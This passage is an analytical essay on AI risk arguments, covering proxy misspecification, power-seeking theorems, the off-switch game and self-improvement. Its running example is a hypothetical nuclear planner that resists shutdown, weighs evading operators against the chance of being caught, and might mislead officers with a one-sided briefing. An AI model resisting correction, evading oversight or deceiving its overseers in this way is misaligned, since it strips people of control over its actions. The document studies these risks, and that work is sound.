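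The number of bits required depends heavily on that condition. Suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The system can reach the cell if it can reach any of them, and the chance of that is about 63%. The requirement then falls from 2.33 million bits to fewer than 4.

The planner example shows why neither extreme is obviously right. The cell "no nuclear weapon explodes today" covers a very broad set of outcomes and is usually attainable. But those outcomes are not equally good, because some include the cyberattack that leads to a submarine launch in hour 30. Splitting the cell to separate the good outcomes from the bad makes each part harder to attain. The case for the theorem would be much stronger if someone showed that no cell could be both broad enough to be reliably attainable and narrow enough to be uniformly good.

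Marklund and colleagues also assume that the designer's preferences are independent of what is attainable. In practice, much of what people want resembles the present world, which is attainable because it exists. A designer may therefore know more about which good outcomes are attainable than the model allows.

Theorem 1 also implies that more power over the world can reduce how much a designer has to specify. If a system could bring about any outcome with certainty, its attainability would be 1, and the designer would need to describe only one good outcome. The theorem compares a perfect maximiser with an uninformed policy, so it does not show that every gain in capability between the two makes a system more dangerous.

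Theorem 1 is not about extinction either. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) examines the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would kill everyone. The paper takes no position on whether the hypothesis is true, but lists features that a model needs before it can be used to test the usual argument for it. For example, the model must include outcomes that represent extinction, and it must let the system take apart almost anything in its environment. The outcomes in Theorem 1 are abstract labels with rewards attached, so nothing in the theorem separates a world without people from one with a badly run power grid.

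### How small an error can do harm

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) measures how good a proxy is by counting the states of the world in which the system's values differ from people's, rather than by information. In its railway example, a system controls two switches, which gives four possible settings. People rate three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains collide, at 0. A system could match the first three ratings exactly and still rate the collision at 1. With those ratings, a weak optimiser would usually choose a harmless setting, but a strong one would crash the trains because it rates that setting highest.

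In a finite world where people consider no state perfect, a proxy objective that is wrong only about the state it ranks highest can provably pass any test that tolerates even one wrong state. A world of 20 on/off switches has more than a million states, and an error about one of them is enough to make the proxy's top-ranked state wrong. The proof shows that such a proxy could pass the test, but it doesn't give the probability that training would produce one.

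A slight error can also come from confusing means with ends, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) showed in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. Suppose reaching a goal gives a reward of 20, the state just before it gives −1, and a system that reaches the goal must wait about 100 steps for another chance. The system does best by going for the goal each time, which gives an average reward of about 0.19 per step. If the proxy instead assigns the intermediate state a reward of 1, because people always seem pleased when the system gets there, then staying in that state forever gives a proxy reward of 1 per step, while going for the goal gives about 0.21. The system therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

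Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had already proved that optimising an incomplete objective can harm its designer's interests, but only for objectives that ignore some attributes. According to Cross and colleagues, Neth made this criticism in 2026 and suggested studying proxies that respond to every attribute in a simplified way. The railway example addresses part of the criticism, because the system's values give some weight to every setting. The theorems of Marklund and colleagues are broader still, since they restrict only how much information the proxy carries, not its form.

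### Systems that do not maximise perfectly

No real system has complete knowledge of its environment. Maier, Maier and David (2025) add in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that trained systems almost never maximise the objective their developers set. A model may be too small to represent the best policy, its training data are a finite sample, and training stops before it finds the best version.

Training errors add a second gap between what developers want and what the system pursues. Maier and colleagues think it plausible that strong optimisation across these gaps makes things worse by default, although a clumsy optimiser could be safer because it may miss the catastrophic policy. Majka and El-Mhamdi's results only partly support their view, since bell-curve errors lead to the mild form of Goodhart's law.

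Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't establish whether most current systems are dangerous in this way. Developers often train a system by reinforcement learning, stop early, and release it with its parameters frozen. Such a system does not explicitly optimise an objective about outcomes when people use it, though it may behave as if it did. The invented planner is closer to the kind of system the theorem describes, because it scores the possible actions every time it decides. Even so, it would have to guess where the enemy's submarines were, and the theorem gives no estimate of how much ignorance would make it safe.

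### When random behaviour is dangerous

The premise that random or simple behaviour is safe is reasonable for Marklund and colleagues' coding agent. An agent that typed at random would be unlikely to write a code change that anyone accepted, let alone one that caused a regional blackout.

A system with a direct connection to launch equipment needs no extraordinary competence of its own to be dangerous, because engineers have already done the difficult work of turning a short message into the destruction of a city. Suppose the system has 1,000 possible commands, one of them launches missiles, and no further check stands in the way. If it sends a random command every minute, it has about a 76% chance of launching within a day. A simple rule such as "launch when the radar shows more than ten objects" could be just as deadly.

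The mathematical result still holds despite this objection, because V₀ is the value of the best uninformed policy and the planner has the option of sending no commands. Doing nothing is harmless as long as officers still do the work they did before the planner was introduced. If the government has dismissed them, an idle planner may leave the country without a working defence, and V₀ falls.

Making a system less capable does not necessarily make it safe. When a system with a bad objective runs a power grid or a codebase, its incompetence protects people. But an incompetent system with launch authority might launch weapons by mistake, while a competent one might launch them because doing so scores well on its objective. Reducing capability may therefore only replace one danger with the other.

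### Limiting optimisation

Weak optimisation can still be useful when the starting point is safe. In Theorem 3, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, the system begins by choosing at random among all the policies that tie for best when nobody has any information. It then shifts probability towards policies with a higher expected proxy reward by multiplying each policy's starting probability by e^(λ × expected proxy reward) and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A larger λ makes the shift stronger.

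The theorem assumes that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that the tied policies sometimes differ in their real value. Under these assumptions, some proxy and some λ above zero give an average true reward above V₀, however little information the designer can convey. The proof uses a proxy that combines a weak signal of the true reward with stronger random noise. A very small push towards this proxy helps on average, because the noise is as likely to favour good policies as bad ones.

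In an invented example with 1,000 policies, 500 are mediocre, with a proxy reward of 0 and a true value of 0.5. Another 499 are good, with a proxy reward of 1 and a true value of 0.9. The last one exploits a flaw in the proxy to get a reward of 3, but its true value is 0.

| λ | Average true value | Chance of the disastrous policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.78 | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 44% |
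| 5 | 0.02 | 98% |

Moderate optimisation gives the best average, and strong optimisation almost guarantees disaster. The true value also rises before it falls in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content recommendation example. But the chance of disaster is already ten times higher at λ = 1 than at λ = 0, even though the average is better. This trade would be good for a recommendation system but terrible for a nuclear planner. Theorem 3 is about the average, so it does not rule out a rare catastrophe.

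If sending no commands is the only policy that ties for best, the system has no other policy to shift towards and stays idle at every λ. The designers could instead start with several harmless policies, such as different radar schedules. The system could then improve on them, but it would never launch, because a policy that starts at zero probability stays at zero.

In practice, developers limit optimisation by keeping a system close to an earlier version of itself during training, or by ending training early. Maier and colleagues want a principled limit for general-purpose AI. They argue that nobody can tell in advance when more optimisation will start to do harm. That is a good reason for caution, but it also makes the limit hard to set. In the table, a designer who could see only the proxy reward would see it keep rising from λ = 0 to λ = 5.

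Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that making a system optimise less strongly would significantly reduce its performance, because it would restrict all of the system's planning. The paper doubts that such a limit would be worthwhile. Cross and colleagues, by contrast, favour designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilisers, over reliance on training before release, because a catastrophic proxy can pass a strict test.

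### Continuing to learn what people want

Marklund and colleagues also propose a second remedy, to stop treating the objective as fixed. The designer could correct the system after seeing what it does, and the system could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn from its surroundings what the designer wants. Economists have long studied a similar arrangement called planned renegotiation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) explains that the parties deliberately sign an incomplete contract and expect to revise it once they know more.

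In the simplified case with 1,000 labels, a designer who must write the proxy in advance needs a safe outcome for every label, which requires 2,330 bits. If the designer can wait until the system has found out which label is attainable, one safe outcome is enough, and the requirement falls to 2.33 bits. Theorem 1 doesn't apply to such a system, because the proxy changes after the system learns about the environment. Marklund and colleagues leave the question of when continual updating prevents a catastrophe to future work.

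The saving depends on the planner asking before it acts and leaving the designer's judgement intact. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes a system that exploits the gaps in a fixed evaluation from one that is capable enough to degrade the evaluation itself. Better evaluation helps against the first but may not help against the second, although the argument about the second is a conjecture. For instance, if the planner's briefing on the cyberattack covered only the first 24 hours, the officers might approve the attack without hearing about the submarines.

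## Instrumental convergence: resisting shutdown and acquiring power

People can correct a machine's objective only if the machine doesn't stop them. Premise 3 gives a reason to think it might, because a system with almost any objective may score higher if it keeps running and gains power.

### Goals that serve other goals

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm and try to acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives because they are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them, as he explained in *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007).

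Omohundro's website, Self-Aware Systems, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. An unplugged robot plays no chess, so the robot will try to stop you from unplugging it, even though no one programmed it to protect itself. If you persist, it will look for a way to stop you permanently. Teaching it checkers would leave less time for chess, so it will resist that too. If it finds out about the internet, it will have a reason to break into other computers and use them to work out better moves. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) remarked that his nine-year-old nephew could explain the shutdown argument to his friends, while very smart people kept disputing it.

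Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, based a general form of the argument on two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent machine might care only about calculating the digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that many intelligent agents will probably pursue the same intermediate goals, because these help achieve many final goals in many situations. Bostrom disliked calling these goals "drives" because the word suggests an urge. People don't normally have an urge to fill in their tax returns, for example, but they do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals.

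Self-preservation is the simplest case. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, even if it doesn't value its own survival. The defence planner therefore has a reason to avoid being shut down early in its 24 hours, but almost none by the last minute.

An agent also has a reason to keep its final goal, since a future version with a different goal would do less to achieve the present one. On the tense day described earlier, striking first scored 0.985 and holding fire scored 0.970. If the programmers add a penalty for foreign deaths, the revised planner will hold fire, which is 0.015 worse by the present formula, so the planner does better by that formula if they never make the change. Bostrom considers keeping the goal a more fundamental reason than survival for software, because an agent that can copy itself has little need to preserve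 any one copy.

Sometimes an agent gains by changing its goal. Bostrom notes that it may do so to win the trust of others. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) gives the example of an agent that changes its goals so that it always honours contracts. If the planner could prove to the enemy that it had adopted a rule against striking first, the enemy might have less reason to attack, and the planner's score for the day could rise.

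Better thinking and better information usually improve an agent's decisions, so Bostrom expects many agents to seek them. But they take resources, and an agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. He mentions the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

Technology and resources help with any goal that involves building something, and even a modest goal may not limit how much of them an agent seeks. Bostrom describes an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly, as long as its objective didn't penalize the checking. Limiting a goal to one place may not help either, because the agent could use resources from elsewhere to defend that place. The planner's objective covers only one country, but seizing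 radars abroad might raise its score. Its 24-hour limit restrains it much more than the geographic limit does.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018) objects that this argument misunderstands what a programmed goal is. According to the paper, a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space that its designers defined. More computing power lets the program look further ahead through legal moves, but hiding the power cable is not a legal move, so the program will never consider it. This is right about chess programs, and it would also be right about a planner that could only rank a list of launch plans. However, the planner in the scenario searches through actions in the real world, including cyberattacks and changes to its own software, so it could also consider actions against the officers who can stop it.

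Designers might avoid the problem by not building such a planner. Everitt and colleagues report Eric Drexler's view that a collection of specialised AI tools could reach superhuman ability without containing any agent that makes long-term plans. They also report that Bostrom and the writer Gwern worry that competing organisations would find it hard to resist making their tools more general and independent.

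### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) states part of this argument mathematically. It uses Markov decision processes, which are models with a finite number of states and actions, where actions lead from one state to another, sometimes by chance. A reward function gives each state a number. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count compared with immediate ones. An optimal policy collects the most reward.

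They defined the power of a state *s* as

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)].

V\*(*s*, γ) is the maximum discounted reward an agent can collect starting from *s*, and R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* at the start, which the agent can't influence. E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is the ability to do well at many different goals.

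For example, suppose the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down permanently can only stay where it is, so its power is 1/2, the average reward of a state. An agent that can either stay in its state forever or move to another and stay there has a power of 2/3, because it can choose the state with the higher reward.

The shutdown result follows from a similar kind of counting. If a system can end up switched off or in any of three working states, and can remain in whichever it reaches, there are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these four states. The switched-off state gets the highest reward in six of them, so in the other 18 the system does best by avoiding shutdown. With 999 working states, shutdown would be best in one assignment out of 1,000.

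Turner and colleagues proved a more general version for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. For any reward function and any state that the agent could stay in forever, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour ending up elsewhere as favour ending up in that state. Shutdown is usually such a state in these models. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions favour not dying immediately, even though most of them don't resemble the game's actual scoring.

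The theorem covers only optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments. The shutdown result also assumes that the agent maximizes only its long-run average reward. Another result by Turner and colleagues holds for every discount rate, but it needs symmetries in the environment that they call hard to satisfy. An agent with a discount rate of γ = 0 maximizes only the next state's reward. If all rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, it is no more likely to choose a move that leads to many later options than one that leads to few. The planner ignores anything after 24 hours, so it falls somewhere between these extremes.

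Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, and they say they don't yet understand when seeking power would disempower anyone else. They point out that counting rearrangements of a reward function gives each one equal weight, whereas designers try to choose a good reward function.

Later work weakened some of the assumptions. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. *The Veto Variable* summarises two other extensions. In 2022 Turner and Tadepalli showed that many kinds of decision-makers tend to seek power if people can redirect them towards different goals. In 2023 Krakovna and Kramar argued formally that an agent whose goal is compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. *The Veto Variable* still urges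 caution about applying results about optimal policies to trained ones.

### Would the planner stop its operators from stopping it?

The theorems are most useful when nobody knows what an agent's objective will be. The programmers wrote the planner's objective, so they can calculate its incentive directly.

Suppose the planner orders the full first strike on the tense day, and there is a 0.1 chance that the operators will stop it. If they do, the planner holds fire and scores 0.970 instead of 0.985. Leaving the operators alone therefore gives it an expected score of

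0.9 × 0.985 + 0.1 × 0.970 = 0.9835.

If the planner prevents the stop, it scores 0.985. Preventing the stop is worth 0.1 × (0.985 − 0.970) = 0.0015.

A perfect maximiser would act on any gain, however small, but interfering with the operators usually has some downside. Suppose the planner has to jam a communications link that also carries radar data, and losing that data lowers its score by 0.002. Jamming then gives 0.983, less than the 0.9835 for leaving the operators alone, so the planner doesn't interfere. It still has an incentive not to be stopped, because it would score higher if the link happened to fail without affecting the radar, but that gain is smaller than the 0.002 it would lose by jamming.

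The risk of getting caught can deter the planner in the same way. Suppose officers would cancel the strike and disconnect the planner for the rest of the day if they caught it interfering. The country would then be slightly worse defended than if the planner held fire, and the score would be 0.960. If the chance of getting caught is *q*, interfering gives an expected score of 0.985 − 0.025*q*, which exceeds 0.9835 only if *q* is below 6%.

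The result changes with the stakes. In the crisis from the first section, striking scored 0.95 and waiting scored 0.80. The table assumes that a planner that gets caught always scores 0.01 less than it would by holding fire.

| Situation | Chance that operators stop the strike | Gain from preventing the stop | Interfering pays if the chance of getting caught is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense day | 0.1 | 0.0015 | 6% |
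| Tense day | 0.5 | 0.0075 | 30% |
| Crisis | 0.1 | 0.015 | 9% |
| Crisis | 0.5 | 0.075 | 47% |

On a quiet day, the planner would not strike anyway, so shutting it down would not prevent a strike. It has the most to gain from interfering with the off switch in a crisis when the operators are likely to disagree with it, which is also when people most need to be able to stop it. An operator who tests the off switch on quiet days would learn very little about whether the planner would interfere in such a crisis.

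Engineers can make interference less attractive by monitoring the planner more closely or separating it from the operators' equipment. They could also subtract points for interfering. A penalty of 0.002 would be enough in the first row of the table, but in the last row it would have to exceed 0.075. As in Hamilton's story, the penalty would also cover only the kinds of interference the programmers had thought of. A one-sided briefing that kept the officers from objecting would take the planner almost no effort and might be very hard to detect. A more capable planner would make the problem worse because it could probably find easier methods and hide them better.

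Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, argues that designers should treat such incentives as features to manage, because they result from giving a system a long-term goal in a particular environment. Fourie also notes that empirical evidence about instrumental goals is limited. The planner's figures are invented, and only experiments on real models can show how AI systems respond to shutdown.

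### How far ignorance of the goal can take the argument

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) studies how agents with unknown goals would weigh power against its drawbacks. In his model, an agent makes a series of choices that lead, sometimes partly by chance, to one of several final outcomes. A random process assigns each outcome a value for the agent. The process favours no outcome in advance and can produce any set of values except one that makes the agent indifferent to every outcome. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries (probability distributions over the outcomes).

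If one position offers every lottery that another offers and at least one more, a random agent is more likely to choose it than the other. A stronger result applies if, whatever the agent values, the position lets it shift a little more probability from worse outcomes to better ones. The agent will then almost certainly choose that position, and will accept a small enough sacrifice or risk to reach it. Tarsney thinks survival usually meets this condition. With some idealisation, an agent that still exists can produce whatever would have happened without it by doing nothing, and it can also do much else.

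Most real choices are less clear, because each option rules out something that another would allow. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In a second position, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that finds three outcomes perfect and one terrible would choose the first position, which guarantees a perfect outcome instead of giving a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that likes only one outcome would choose the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3. Tarsney uses such examples to prove that no ranking of all positions by power can predict what random agents will choose.

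He thinks the prediction is more reliable for agents that have a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. The power to bring about any outcome is attractive whatever the agent values, unless its prospects are already very good or it would have to sacrifice too much in the attempt. The exception matters for the planner because its score is a probability, which can't exceed 1. On the tense day, complete control over the world would raise that score by at most 0.015 above what it gets from an unopposed strike. Even in the crisis, the gain would be at most 0.05. The planner would therefore have little reason to seek world domination unless it could achieve it within the day and with little loss to its score.

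The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doubts that power is one of them. Tarsney quotes Gallow's complaint that some definitions of power make the thesis trivial. If power means the ability to pursue your ends without sacrificing anything, it is obviously useful. Tarsney answers that his own results are not trivial in this way, because they predict that agents will make sacrifices to gain power and because they cover more specific goals such as survival and gathering information.

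### Useful power and catastrophic power

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the instrumental convergence thesis, as people usually defend it, falls well short of what the argument for existential risk needs. It is harder to show that agents would pursue power than to show that power would help them achieve many different goals, and harder still to show that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

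Thorstad makes three objections to the theorem of Turner and colleagues. The first is that it is mainly about avoiding shutdown. An AI that was already trying to disempower humanity would probably resist being switched off, but resisting shutdown doesn't by itself show that an AI wants to disempower anyone. The second is that Turner and colleagues offer little argument for their conjecture about resources, which would help to link the two. The third, which he takes from Gallow, is that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options, since it could leave fewer agents to interact with.

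Another objection concerns how the theorem counts states. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which Thorstad calls Dreamland. An agent that enters Dreamland can move freely inside it but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Either the danger is easy to solve, or a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them all similarly. In the second case, the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, which also weakens the original argument about shutdown.

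Thorstad's last objection is that we learn little about an agent by rearranging its values. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the two values would turn him into a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible actions creates many more bad arrangements without making him any more likely to have one of them. Similarly, an AI that is reasonably good at learning values and has reasonably good training might be very unlikely to end up with most of the arrangements the theorem counts.

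This is a strong case against using the theorem to predict that AI in general will try to take over the world, but it applies less to the planner. Thorstad refrains from robbing banks because he cares about things besides money, whereas the planner's formula contains nothing that could outweigh a higher score. The programmers also wrote down the planner's values, so no one needs to guess which values it would get from training. And the planner could cause a nuclear catastrophe without disempowering humanity, by blocking one order from its operators for a few minutes.

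Thorstad would probably reply that nobody needs to build an advanced AI with such a primitive objective. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that language models can recognise a disastrous reading of a simple instruction. But a planner could predict why people would condemn a strike and still order it, if those reasons did not affect its score.

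Tarsney also doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and he is unsure how hard it will be to remove a tendency to seek power. In response to demands for more precise probabilities, he says that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would have this tendency is more than enough to worry about. He thinks it matters more whether the agent would seek power even when its chance of success was small and the consequences of failure would be severe for it. This is the same question as the one about the planner and its operators, except that nobody knows this agent's values or its chances of getting caught.

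Tarsney leaves open the question of when one agent's power comes at the expense of another's. In his example, several friends are ordering a pizza, and each would accept any toppings another suggested. Each has complete control over the order without having to take it from the others. But if the planner and its officers disagree about a missile launch, the planner can guarantee a strike only if the officers can't stop it.

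### Rivals and militarisation

Turchin and Denkenberger argue that a self-improving AI with unbounded goals would also have to prepare for war, because its goals would conflict with those of other powerful agents. They call this militarisation, which includes any means of killing opponents or changing their will without negotiating. Disarming a country's nuclear weapons would count even if it looked peaceful, because the country would treat it as an act of war.

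The AI's possible enemies include the owners who could switch it off, nation states, other teams building AI, other AIs, and enemies that don't exist yet, such as an AI that someone might build later. Turchin and Denkenberger calculate that if 1,000 teams each succeeded at a random time within one year, the gap between the first success and the second would typically be around eight hours. They admit that most teams are working on narrow AI, so there may be far fewer real competitors.

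They expect the greatest violence from an AI that is powerful but not yet superintelligent. It would have little time and might choose a crude plan, such as provoking a nuclear war to eliminate its rivals. An AI with much more advanced technology could probably win without killing anyone. If they are right, the danger doesn't simply keep growing with capability, contrary to what premise 2 suggests.

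Turchin and Denkenberger's most important point for the planner is that an AI is likely to advance faster if its owners cooperate with it. An AI that rebels early has to escape from human control and improve itself at the same time. Escaping favours a small program that pays attention to the outside world, while self-improvement favours a larger one that spends a long time examining itself. The AI would also make enemies of its owners, who would then not be there to help if its software stopped working. Armed forces are the owners most likely to help an AI gain power over the outside world, so Turchin and Denkenberger expect military projects to have an advantage. In that case, the AI may not need to seize any weapons, because its owners will want it to have them.

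Two such AIs could fight even if both had benevolent goals. Each could offer to show the other its source code to prove its intentions, but either might suspect that the code was fake. They could then arm against each other and attack cities, or build doomsday weapons with incompatible conditions for use. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that two military AIs that had been stable for a long time might attack each other within minutes or even milliseconds. They compare this with the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, to which high-speed computerised trading contributed.

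They also describe how each of their five functions of military AI could fail without any self-improvement:

- A strategic planner could advise leaders "to strike first now or lose forever".
- A system that directly controls all forces could pass on a wrong command to all of them.
- An early warning system could raise a false alarm, and people might find it harder to recognise the mistake if AI ran the system.
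- A system that designs weapons could be unexpectedly good at it and produce something worse than nuclear weapons.
- A cyberweapon could provoke a war or rewrite the goals of the other side's AI.

The strategic planner is closest to the AI in this scenario. It could give its advice because it calculated correctly from a bad objective, or because it was much worse at real war than at the games it had trained on.

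The argument for militarisation is weaker than this list. It relies heavily on historical analogies, such as the two telephone patents filed within hours of each other in 1876, and doesn't estimate how likely each step is. It also assumes an AI with much broader goals than the planner's. Turchin and Denkenberger write that an AI without the subgoal of world domination would probably have a relatively small effect on global events. The planner is a counterexample, since it doesn't have that subgoal but is directly connected to nuclear missiles. Several of the failures on their list don't require the subgoal either.

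One remedy they suggest is an AI that doesn't create new subgoals. They warn that this would protect people only from that AI, because a rival that ignored the restriction might gain an advantage.

### The off-switch game

If a system with a fixed objective has a reason to resist correction, designers could try to build one that has a reason to accept it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot is considering an action that would be worth U to a person. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off for a value of 0, or wait and let the person decide. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but doesn't know U. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), U is drawn at random, and only the person knows the result.

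A person who always decides correctly will let the robot act if U is positive and switch it off if U is negative. The three options then have the following values for the robot.

- Acting at once: E[U], the average of the values that the robot considers possible.
- Switching itself off: 0.
- Waiting: E[max(U, 0)], the average after replacing every negative value with 0.

Waiting for the person to decide is never worse for the robot than acting at once or switching itself off. Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the person will prevent the bad result. The robot therefore gains 4 over acting at once by leaving the off switch alone.

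Waiting can still be the better choice when the person sometimes makes mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 20 = 6.8, which is more than acting at once is worth. Waiting remains better as long as the person is wrong less than a third of the time.

A robot that is certain the action is worth 10, by contrast, gains nothing from the off switch, because it gets 10 whether it acts at once or waits for a person who always decides correctly. If the person makes the wrong decision even 1% of the time, waiting is worth 9.9 and the robot does better by bypassing her. A robot with a fixed objective can be just as certain when its objective is wrong. This is the problem with the argument, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues anticipate, that a robot doesn't need an off switch if it knows exactly what people want.

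The planner is uncertain about many things, such as where the enemy's submarines are, but it is certain of its objective. If an officer stops a strike because it would kill 20 million people, the planner doesn't learn that it should have counted those people. It treats the officer's decision only as something that may raise or lower the chance of a missile landing at home. Russell therefore wants machines to remain uncertain about the true objective, so that they can learn about it when a person decides to stop them.

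A fixed objective doesn't always lead the planner to resist, because the officers may have information that it lacks. Suppose they stop the strike on 10% of tense days, and only when they have private information that the enemy is standing down. On those days, holding fire would score 0.999, while striking would still score 0.985. Letting the officers decide then gives an average score of 0.9 × 0.985 + 0.1 × 0.999 = 0.9864, and preventing them from stopping the strike would lower that average by 0.0014. The planner will accept correction from these officers as long as it estimates that they have better information about the enemy than it does. It will have less reason to do so as its own information improves, and it has no such reason to accept correction from officers who object on moral grounds.

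Uncertainty about the objective may not be enough to keep the robot waiting for the person's decision. As the robot learns what she wants, it has less to gain from waiting, and if it becomes confident in a mistaken view, it may start to bypass her. Delay can also do harm. In the example where the person is wrong 10% of the time, waiting is worth 2.8 more than acting at once, so even an uncertain robot will act without her if the delay causes a loss greater than 2.8. That could easily happen in a nuclear crisis, when enemy missiles may arrive before the officers have finished deciding.

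## What self-improvement adds

Whether officers can stop the planner depends partly on how far its abilities exceed theirs. Premise 4 is that self-improvement raises a system's capability faster than people can check it. As the weaker version of the argument showed, the planner could strike in a crisis without this, but self-improvement could also lead it to attack on quiet days, when it would otherwise wait. People use "self-improvement" to mean three different processes, and the chances to intervene differ greatly among them.

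A deployed system may change its own software. For example, a planner connected to launch systems could rewrite its search routine overnight so that an hour's search takes a minute, and stay connected throughout. Nobody has to install the change, so there is no obvious moment for anyone to object.

An AI may also design its successor. The planner could write and train a replacement that shares none of its code, but unless it could also connect the replacement to the launch systems, someone else would have to do so.

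AI laboratories are handing more of their research to AI. Current models write code, choose experiments and help train the next model, while people set the goals and decide what to release. No single system improves itself in this process, and a defence ministry may see none of it until it buys the resulting model.

### The intelligence explosion

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people could, and those machines could design still better ones. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

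The argument gives a reason to think that a machine could design a better one, but not that each improvement would take less time than the last. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. If every further gain needs much more work, a smarter machine may still make slower progress than the machine that designed it.

Suppose a machine needs 12 months to double its capability, and every doubling also doubles the speed at which it does research. Each later doubling will then take less time than the one before if it requires less than twice as much work, and more time if it requires more than twice as much.

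| Work for each doubling, compared with the previous one | Second doubling takes | Ninth doubling takes | All nine take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 9 months | 1.2 months | 3.7 years |
| Twice as much | 12 months | 12 months | 9 years |
| Three times as much | 18 months | 26 years | 75 years |

In the top row, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into four years. No real process does that, but growth could be extremely fast until it reached some physical limit. If the work more than doubles each time, progress slows however clever the machine becomes.

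On a quiet day, the planner prefers to strike once the chance that an enemy missile survives falls below 1 in 10,000. That chance starts at 5%, so if each doubling of capability halves it, nine doublings are enough, which is why the table stops there. The planner therefore doesn't need an intelligence explosion to become more dangerous, although diminishing returns could delay the danger for decades.

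The planner may also be unable to keep halving that chance. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that AI may improve sensors dramatically, but physics limits how much usable information, such as a submarine's engine noise, reaches them through churning seawater. They add that nobody can hack the weapons directly because they have no network connection, though an attack on the systems that transmit launch orders might work. If the planner can't find the last submarine, it gains little by planning the rest of the attack better.

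The gain in research speed can also be limited because AI speeds up only part of the work. If AI did half the work instantly and people did the other half at their old pace, the whole would take half as long. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering makes overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only some of the labour, new algorithms also depend on computing power for experiments, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress. The rest comes from using more computing power and data to train models.

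### How much AI research AI now does

The most direct evidence about the laboratory process is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic let METR examine internal data and interview staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably caused most of the acceleration. METR also saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

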